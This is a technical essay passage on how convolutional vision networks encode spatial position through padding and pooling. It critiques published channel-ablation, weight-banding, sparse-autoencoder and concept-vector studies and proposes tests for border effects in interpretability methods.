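To find out whether a network uses its position-carrying channels, Islam's team ranked the channels of DeepLabv3, a segmentation network for street scenes, and removed those at the top. The network's prediction for each pixel doesn't come from a single pooled vector, so here the team pooled the maps only to rank them. For each photograph $x$ they made a mirror image $Fx$ by flipping it from left to right. If $\bar h_c$ is the average of channel $c$, its position score is

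$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lvert \bar h_c(x) - \bar h_c(Fx)\rvert,$$

where $D$ is the set of validation photographs. The reasoning is that a flip changes where the objects are but not what they are, so a channel that changes a lot must encode position.

The team set the highest-ranked of the 2,048 channels to zero without retraining the network. Before any channels were removed, the network's mIoU, the mean overlap of predicted and true regions, was 74.0%. Removing the top 100 channels lowered it to 71.9%, compared with 73.4% for 100 random channels. Removing the top 500 lowered it to 64.7%, compared with 70.5% for 500 random channels. Among successive groups of 100 channels, removing higher-ranked groups generally lowered mIoU more.

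Three pedestrian detectors gave similar results. Removing the top 100 channels of Faster R-CNN, for example, raised its error from 30.3 to 34.4, while removing 100 random ones raised it to 31.9.

The ranked channels clearly matter more than random ones, but position may not be the reason. The score doesn't adjust for how active a channel is. A channel whose average falls from 10 to 9.5 when the image flips scores 0.5, while one that drops from 0.2 to zero scores only 0.2, even though its response may depend entirely on position. The ranking therefore favours strongly active channels, and removing them could do more damage regardless of what they detect. Random channels with similar average activity would have been a better control.

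### Why a flip doesn't isolate position

Flipping a photograph also reverses the direction everything in it faces. A detector for left-facing cars will respond less when the cars face right, even if it responds to left-facing cars equally well at every position.

The edge detector from the beginning shows how large this effect can be. Its responses to the dark-to-bright row average 1.2. In the flipped row, bright turns to dark, so its responses are zero or negative and average 0 after a ReLU. The channel would get a high position score even though, without padding or stride, it is perfectly equivariant to translation.

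Islam et al. anticipate part of this objection. Because filters can be asymmetric, they repeat the ranking in two ways, using a copy of the network with mirrored filters. One control passes the original and the flipped photograph through the mirrored network. The other passes the original photograph through both networks and compares the results. Removing the top channels in either new ranking again did more harm than removing random ones.

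Neither control separates orientation from position, however. Let $g(x)$ be the pooled vector of the original network and $g'(x)$ that of the mirrored one. Mirroring both the image and the filters mirrors the feature maps and leaves their averages unchanged, so

$$g'(Fx) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g'(x) = g(Fx).$$

The first control then measures $\lvert g'(x) - g'(Fx)\rvert = \lvert g(Fx) - g(x)\rvert$, and the second measures $\lvert g(x) - g'(x)\rvert = \lvert g(x) - g(Fx)\rvert$, so both equal the original score. These equalities are exact only if the padding and the sampling grid are symmetric. The photographs are 2,048 pixels wide, and ResNet-50's strided layers use their padding unevenly at that even width, so the three rankings could differ a little. Their agreement is still not evidence against the orientation explanation.

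The team also looked for channels specific to one side of the image. They chose photographs with pedestrians only in the left half, flipped them, and ranked the channels by how much more active they were before the flip. They repeated this for the right half. Removing 10 left-specific channels lowered the mIoU in the left half by 0.6 points, compared with 0.08 points for 10 right-specific ones. In the supplement, removing channels specific to either side did more harm on that side than on the other.

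A channel's overall activity can't explain that pattern, so the pattern is better evidence than the general ranking. However, the orientation of the lines a channel detects can still explain it. In a photograph taken along a street, the left kerb rises towards the right as it recedes, while the right kerb rises towards the left. A channel that detects lines rising to the right would be active mostly in the left half, and removing it would do most harm there, even if it responded identically to the same line everywhere. Photographs with pedestrians only on the left may well show more pavement on that side too, which would give the channel a high left-specific score.

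Moving an object without flipping it would separate the two explanations. The images that Lee and colleagues made have this property, but they analysed the output vector as a whole. For single channels, one could calculate

$$q_c = \frac{\text{variance of } \bar h_c \text{ across positions of one object}}{\text{variance of } \bar h_c \text{ across objects at one position}}.$$

$q_c$ would be near zero for a detector of left-facing cars that responded equally well everywhere, and high for a detector of cars on the left of the image. The denominator corrects for a channel's overall activity, similar in spirit to the comparison between different objects in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*. Moving the object in steps of one total stride would also keep the sampling phase fixed. Repeating the removal test on the channels with the highest $q_c$ would show how much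 segmentation depends on position. But an object on a blank canvas is very unlike a street scene, so it would be worth checking the ranking on slightly shifted crops as well.

### Stripes in the weights of the last layer

Pooling may also influence what the layers before it learn. In *Weight Banding*, part of the Circuits thread, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) reduced each filter's input channels to three groups and displayed these as colours. In the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the filters showed an unusual pattern of horizontal stripes. The weights hardly changed from left to right but differed strongly between the top, middle and bottom rows.

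To find the cause, Petrov and colleagues trained a simpler network that also developed the stripes, then changed one thing at a time. Training on photographs rotated by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so they depend on the images. Replacing global average pooling with a fully connected layer that had separate weights for each position eliminated the stripes. The team then repeated both changes in the three standard networks. Rotation had the same effect in all three, but removing the pooling eliminated the stripes only in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, not in VGG-19. The team suggests that striped filters are a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy.

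A filter can carry position information through global pooling without responding differently at different positions. Suppose one channel detects sky and another detects grass. Their averages are the same whether the sky is above the grass or below it. A filter with positive weights for sky in its top row and for grass in its bottom row, and a threshold high enough to require both, responds only when the sky is on top. Its average therefore depends on the vertical order, even though the filter responds equally to the same arrangement anywhere in an unpadded map. The stripes are thus evidence that networks convert relative position into differences between channels, but they don't by themselves show that any channel encodes absolute position.

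In practice, relative and absolute height are hard to separate in the last layer. For a 224-pixel image, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 maps there, so a 3 × 3 filter covers nearly half the height of the image. At the top of the map, the filter's top row falls on the padding, so the filter may pick up absolute height as well.

The stripes fit other signs that these networks depend more on height than on horizontal position. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that channels detecting only the top or bottom border were more common than those detecting only the left or right. Lee and colleagues found that features changed more when an object moved vertically than when it moved horizontally. They suspected that the random left-right flips used in training caused this, but two AlexNets trained briefly, one with flips and one without, showed no clear difference. AlexNet has no global average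 pooling and no stripes, but the weights of its first fully connected layer vary strongly with height.

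## What interpretability methods assume about position, and tests of it

Researchers usually label a channel a "wheel detector" using a method that combines its activations from many photographs and positions, and they rarely look at its cells one by one. Most of these methods treat all the cells of a channel alike at some step, so a channel that responds more strongly at the border can get the wrong label.

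### Where each method treats cells alike

Network Dissection compares a channel's activations with outlines that people drew around objects and textures. Net2Vec does the same with a weighted combination of channels. Feature visualisation starts from an image of noise and changes it until the chosen channel responds strongly. A sparse autoencoder describes a cell's activations as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates a layer's activations for images of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for other images.

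In the table, $h_{c,i,j}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the list of all channels' activations at that cell.

| Method | What it computes | What all cells share |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | whether $h_{c,i,j} > T_c$ | the threshold $T_c$ |
| Net2Vec | $\sum_c w_c\, h_{c,i,j}$ | the weights $w_c$ |
| Feature visualisation of a channel | $\sum_{i,j} h_{c,i,j}$ | an equal weight in the sum |
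| Sparse autoencoder | $b + \sum_k f_k(h_{i,j})\, d_k$ | the dictionary $d_k$ and the functions $f_k$ |
| Concept activation vector | $\sum_{c,i,j} v_{c,i,j}\, h_{c,i,j}$ | nothing |

Network Dissection is the most exposed to border effects, because it uses a single activation threshold for each channel. If the border raises a channel's activations, a threshold low enough for the interior is too low at the border.

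Net2Vec can correct some border effects. Suppose a wheel channel's activation is $p + m$, where $p$ is the response to a wheel and $m$ is the border effect, and another channel's activation is $m$. The weights 1 and −1 then recover $p$ at every cell. Net2Vec can learn these weights only if its training images include wheels near the border. No fixed weights can undo a border effect that depends on the pattern in a more complicated way. Schwalbe describes a later variant that applies the weights to a window of several cells to take in more context, but it still uses the same weights at every position.

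Feature visualisation has the opposite weakness of missing a border mark that is the same in every image. Such a mark only adds a constant to the sum over cells, so the finished picture looks the same with or without it. A visualisation and a set of photographs that strongly activate the channel can therefore indicate different features.

A concept activation vector has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so the method doesn't assume that positions are interchangeable. This makes the vectors very long, and according to Schwalbe, some later methods save memory by averaging each channel over all positions. The vectors in these later methods have one weight per channel and treat all positions alike.

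### How much the border cells can matter

The outermost ring of an $N \times N$ map contains $N^2 - (N-2)^2 = 4(N-1)$ cells. For a 224-pixel image, InceptionV1 has 28 × 28 maps in the mixed3 layers, 14 × 14 in mixed4 and 7 × 7 in mixed5. The ring's share of the cells rises from about one in seven in mixed3 to almost half in mixed5.

The border's share of the highest activations can be much larger. Suppose a method sets a channel's threshold so that 0.5% of all activations exceed it. Suppose also that interior and border activations are normally distributed with the same spread, but the border's average is higher. The last two columns show how many of the activations above the threshold then come from the border.

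| Map | Border cells | Share of cells | Share of top 0.5%, border raised by half a standard deviation | Share of top 0.5%, border raised by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 108 of 784 | 13.8% | 39% | 72% |
| 14 × 14 | 52 of 196 | 26.5% | 60% | 87% |
| 7 × 7 | 24 of 49 | 49.0% | 81% | 96% |

Half a standard deviation is in the middle of the range that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' measurements of ResNet-50 suggest, although picture content accounts for part of it. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the percentages only illustrate the size of the risk.

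The raised border also reduces detections in the interior. In a 14 × 14 map with no border effect, the threshold is 2.58 standard deviations above the interior average. Raising the border by one standard deviation moves the threshold to 3.13, and interior cells then exceed it only about a sixth as often. The mask follows the image border and leaves out most of the wheels. It may best match "sky" if only the top border is raised, or "road" or "grass" if only the bottom is.

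For a padding-aware neuron, the threshold could exclude every interior cell. This would happen if all 52 border cells in a 14 × 14 map were more active than any interior cell, because 0.5% of the activations is only about one cell per image. Ranking photographs by the channel's maximum activation would then have the same problem, because the maximum would always be at the border.

Lowered activations at the border do less damage. Even if no border cell ever passes the threshold, the threshold falls only from 2.58 to 2.47, so the label will probably still fit the interior. But the researcher would not learn that the channel misses wheels near the edge.

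### Sparse autoencoders trained on shuffled cells

A sparse autoencoder's training loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each cell. Shuffling the cells doesn't change the sum, so training doesn't depend on where a cell came from. The dictionary can still contain information about position if the activations do.

If the border adds the same activations to every cell along it, the autoencoder may learn a dictionary element for this addition. That element would be active along the border of every photograph, and the other elements could describe the content alone. But if the border changes the response to each pattern differently, the dictionary might need one element for a curve in the interior and another for the same curve at the border. A researcher who looked at example photographs without noting where each element was active could mistake the two elements for duplicates.

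Gorton sampled the ten positions in each photograph with probability proportional to the size of their activations, because most positions show background and have small activations. If border cells in a 28 × 28 map are as active as the others, about 1.4 of the ten come from the outermost ring on average. The number is about 2.4 if border cells are twice as active, and 0.7 if they are half as active. A border effect can therefore change how many border activations the autoencoder receives, as well as their values.

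To interpret the dictionary elements, Gorton chose photographs at ten activation levels between zero and the maximum. This is safer than looking only at the top examples, because raised activations at the border are likely to dominate the highest level more than the others. The main result is a set of curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covered. It also seems safe from border effects, since Gorton confirmed the orientations with synthetic curves. The paper describes no comparison of the same curve at different positions.

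*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, taking the ten cells with the largest activations from each photograph. In a 14 × 14 map, all ten could come from the 52 border cells if the border were active enough, or from the middle, where photographers tend to put their subject.

Some dictionary elements in mixed4b and mixed4c seem to detect animals only on the left side of the picture, or only on the right. Others seem to detect animals facing left or right, and one in mixed4c seems to detect animals near the bottom. The autoencoder receives one cell at a time, without its coordinates. If an element depends on an animal's place in the picture, the activations of a single cell must carry that information.

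These elements rely heavily on InceptionV1's 5 × 5 filters, which reach into the padding when centred on a cell in the two outermost rings. Those rings contain 96 of the 196 cells in a 14 × 14 map, so a border effect is a plausible explanation. But the composition of photographs could produce the same pattern. An animal looking to the right often stands on the left of a photograph, with open space in front of it, so a detector for right-facing animals would seem to prefer the left side. Bozoukov describes no test that separates the two explanations. One such test would be to move a cut-out animal across a plain background without flipping it, ideally in steps of 16 pixels, the total stride of these layers.

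*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) re-examined InceptionV1's curve detectors using a dictionary whose elements are groups of directions. A single group of 16 directions stayed active for curves of every orientation, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder uses a separate element for each range of orientations. As a synthetic curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's activations followed a closed path. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the path's variance.

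To check that the faster waves were real, they kept only the slowest wave in the input and replaced the rest with random noise of the same energy. The two faster waves almost disappeared, each falling to 0.04% of the variance. This rules out random noise as their source, but not the sampling grid. Turning a curve may also move it relative to the grid. The sampling phase would then change in a fixed way and return to its starting value after a full turn, so it could add regular waves of its own. The total stride in these layers is 8, so repeating the test with the curves displaced by one to seven pixels would show how much the grid contributes.

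Vision transformers also carry positional information, although it doesn't have to come from padding. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that rearranging an image's patches doesn't change the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Yet when they averaged DINOv2's activations at each patch position over many images, the averages formed a pattern resembling the image grid.

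### Concept vectors for the left and the right

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether a concept activation vector can depend on where the concept appears. They trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images containing the concept from those for random images. The vector $v$ consists of the classifier's weights. To find out whether the concept matters to class $k$, they calculated how quickly the class score $y_k$ rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of $v$:

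$$S_k(x) = \sum_{i,j} \nabla_{i,j}\, y_k(x) \cdot v_{i,j}.$$

Here $v_{i,j}$ is the part of the vector at cell $(i,j)$, and $\nabla_{i,j}\, y_k(x)$ gives how strongly each channel's activation at that cell affects the score for image $x$. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of images in class $k$ for which $S_k(x)$ is positive. Random vectors usually score about 0.5.

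Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent with respect to two locations, such as left and right, if

$$a_{\text{left}} \cdot v > a_{\text{right}} \cdot v$$

for every image with the concept on the left and every image with it on the right, where $a$ stands for the layer's activations. The vector then means "stripes on the left" rather than just "stripes". This definition is stricter than the evidence can be, since the classifiers typically reach an accuracy of 80% to 95%, so some exceptions are likely.

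A layer is called spatially dependent if some function can calculate a concept's location from the layer's activations. A perfectly equivariant layer meets this definition too, because moving the concept in the image moves the activations. Spatial dependence in a layer or vector is therefore not evidence that a channel responds differently at different positions.

For a controlled test, the team created Elements, a set of synthetic images 256 pixels wide, each containing four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. In one version, some classes also depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". (In an appendix, the triangle classes distinguish top from bottom, but in the results they distinguish left from right.) The team trained a six-layer convolutional network on these images until its training accuracy exceeded 99.99%, so the network had to use location.

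They then made sets of example images with stripes only on the left, only on the right, or anywhere. For each set they trained 30 vectors, each time contrasting the examples with a different selection of random images. To see which cells a vector depends on, they calculated its spatial norm, the length $\lVert v_{i,j} \rVert_2$ of its part at each cell. They used this instead of the average weight because large positive and negative weights in the same cell can cancel out in an average.

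The average spatial norms were uniform when the stripes could be anywhere and concentrated on one side when the stripes were always on that side. The activations for left and right stripes also had clearly separate distributions along the left and right vectors. The team therefore rejected its null hypothesis that concept activation vectors can't be spatially dependent.

A single vector is less reliable than an average over many. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each vector for "striped" had its own uneven spatial pattern, which changed with the random images used for contrast. Only the average was uniform. A researcher who inspects one vector could therefore mistake random variation for a real dependence on position.

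For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, as did those for stripes and triangles anywhere. The scores for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Nicolson and colleagues conclude from this difference that the network is not translation invariant with respect to these concepts. They also report preliminary evidence of similar but weaker differences in a vision transformer.

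The researchers couldn't choose where a concept appeared in ImageNet photographs, so they covered either the middle or the edges with grey. The spatial norms of the resulting vectors again matched the visible area. For some concepts, the TCAV score was above the random level with the vector from one region and below it with the vector from the other, as in the anemone fish class. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such differences are.

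### What a difference in scores can prove

The last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling is a useful limiting case. The influence of channel $c$ on class $k$ is $V_{k,c}/N$ in each of the $N$ cells, so

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c V_{k,c} \sum_{i,j} v_{c,i,j}.$$

Moving the weights of $v$ from the left cells to the right cells doesn't change this sum, so position can't affect the TCAV score. The sum is also the same for every image, so the score is always either 0 or 1, which is why Nicolson and colleagues leave out the last layer.

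In earlier layers, the influence of a cell depends on which later ReLUs are active, and so on where the objects are in the image. This can produce different scores for the middle and the edges even in a network that is perfectly invariant. Take a row of three cells with activations $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and the class score

$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i - 1).$$

An object gives its cell an activation of 2 and leaves the others at 0. The score is 1 regardless of the object's position. Suppose every photograph in the class shows the object in the middle. A small change in the middle cell changes the score, but a small change in an outer cell doesn't, because that cell stays below the threshold. The vector (0, 1, 0) for the middle therefore has a TCAV score of 1, and the vector (1, 0, 1) for the edges has a TCAV score of 0.

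The difference comes entirely from the composition of the photographs. Anemone fish are probably also more often in the middle of the picture than at its edges, so the ImageNet result doesn't prove that ResNet-50 treats the two areas differently. The Elements result is stronger because the classes depend on location by design, so an accurate network must distinguish left from right. A comparison with the class "striped triangles", which may lie anywhere, would still be a useful control. If the test works as intended, the left and right vectors should have about equal scores for that class.

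For natural photographs, one could calculate both scores on copies of each image with the object moved to many positions. Any remaining difference between the middle and the edges would then be evidence about the network. This check follows from the three-cell example and isn't part of the published test.

Nicolson and colleagues also applied their method to a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned to recognise melanoma. The spatial norms for medical concepts were highest in the centre, where the skin lesion always is. Those for "dark corners" were highest in the corners in earlier layers. Those for "dark borders" were high only at the top, which suggested that the example images mostly had dark borders there.

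The team then trained new vectors on randomly flipped copies of the example images. The classifiers became more accurate, but the norms for dark borders changed only slightly. The team was surprised that the network still represented this concept unevenly. ResNet-50 uses padding unevenly when the image width is an even number, which may explain the result. Running the same test at 225 pixels would show whether it does.

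Few researchers seem to check for any of this. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that used concept activation vectors in medical imaging and computer vision. Almost none had tested for the problems they describe, and the exceptions had only compared vectors from several layers.

### Checks for a single channel

A researcher can test a channel before combining its cells. In the table, "published" marks a check that the named researchers have used on convolutional networks, and "inferred" marks a check that follows from their findings.

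| Check | Sign of a position effect | Limitation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each cell over many photographs | Lines or a frame in the average map | Picture content also varies with position | Published (Alsallakh and colleagues) |
| Use blank images | Any difference between cells | Misses channels that combine the border with content | Published (Islam and colleagues, Alsallakh and colleagues) |
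| Change the padding but keep the weights | Activations change, usually near the border | The new padding has effects of its own | Published (Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues) |
| Replace the padding with the real surroundings | The average change at a cell is not zero | Requires larger photographs | Published for whole layers (Lin and colleagues), inferred for single channels |
| Move a pattern one pixel at a time | The response varies within one total stride | Applies only to the pattern tested | Published for selected maps (Azulay and Weiss), inferred as a routine test |
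| Analyse border cells separately | A different threshold, label or set of examples | Border effects can reach further in | Published for activations (Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues), inferred for labels |

The average map is the easiest place to start. With 1,000 photographs, the random error in each cell's average is about 0.03 standard deviations, small enough to detect a border effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Using random crops from much larger photographs would reduce differences in content between cells, because each cell would cover a similar mixture of sky, ground and objects.

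Blank images avoid the problem of content, and using several colours guards against a colour that matches the padding. But a channel such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_i + m_i - 1)$, which detects wheels only near the left border, may show no effect of position on a blank image, because the image contains no wheel. So a channel that passes the blank-image test still needs to be tested with its preferred pattern.

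A test that replaces the padding with the real surroundings is more informative if it averages the changes in a channel's response both with and without their signs. Increases and decreases can cancel, so a channel whose signed average is near zero can still respond unreliably at the border.

The number of positions needed for the moving-pattern test depends on the total stride. In InceptionV1 the total stride is 8 in mixed3, 16 in mixed4 and 32 in mixed5, so covering every sampling phase in both directions takes 64, 256 or 1,024 placements. Moving the pattern in steps of one total stride takes far fewer placements and is enough to test for a border effect.

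Analysing border cells separately often means leaving out more than one ring. In mixed4, the 5 × 5 filters can carry the effect of padding two cells further in with each layer. Even without border effects from earlier layers, padding could affect the outer two cells on each side in mixed4a, four in mixed4b, six in mixed4c and every cell in mixed4d. The effect may be very weak near the middle, so it makes more sense to compare the rings one by one and find where the activations level off. In a 7 × 7 map, they may never level off.

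Testing a sparse autoencoder for position dependence only requires storing each sampled cell's coordinates along with its activations. One can then compare the fraction of each dictionary element's active cells that lie in the outermost ring with the ring's share of all sampled cells. The ring makes up 13.8% of a 28 × 28 map, but this would be the wrong baseline for Gorton's autoencoders, because cells with large activations were more likely to be sampled.

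All of these checks concern a channel's response. To test whether its role is also the same across positions, one could move a pattern together with its surroundings in steps of one total stride. At each position, one would add the same small amount to the channel's activation in the cell that responds to the pattern, and measure the change in the class score. In a network with global average pooling and no border effects, the change would be the same at every position.
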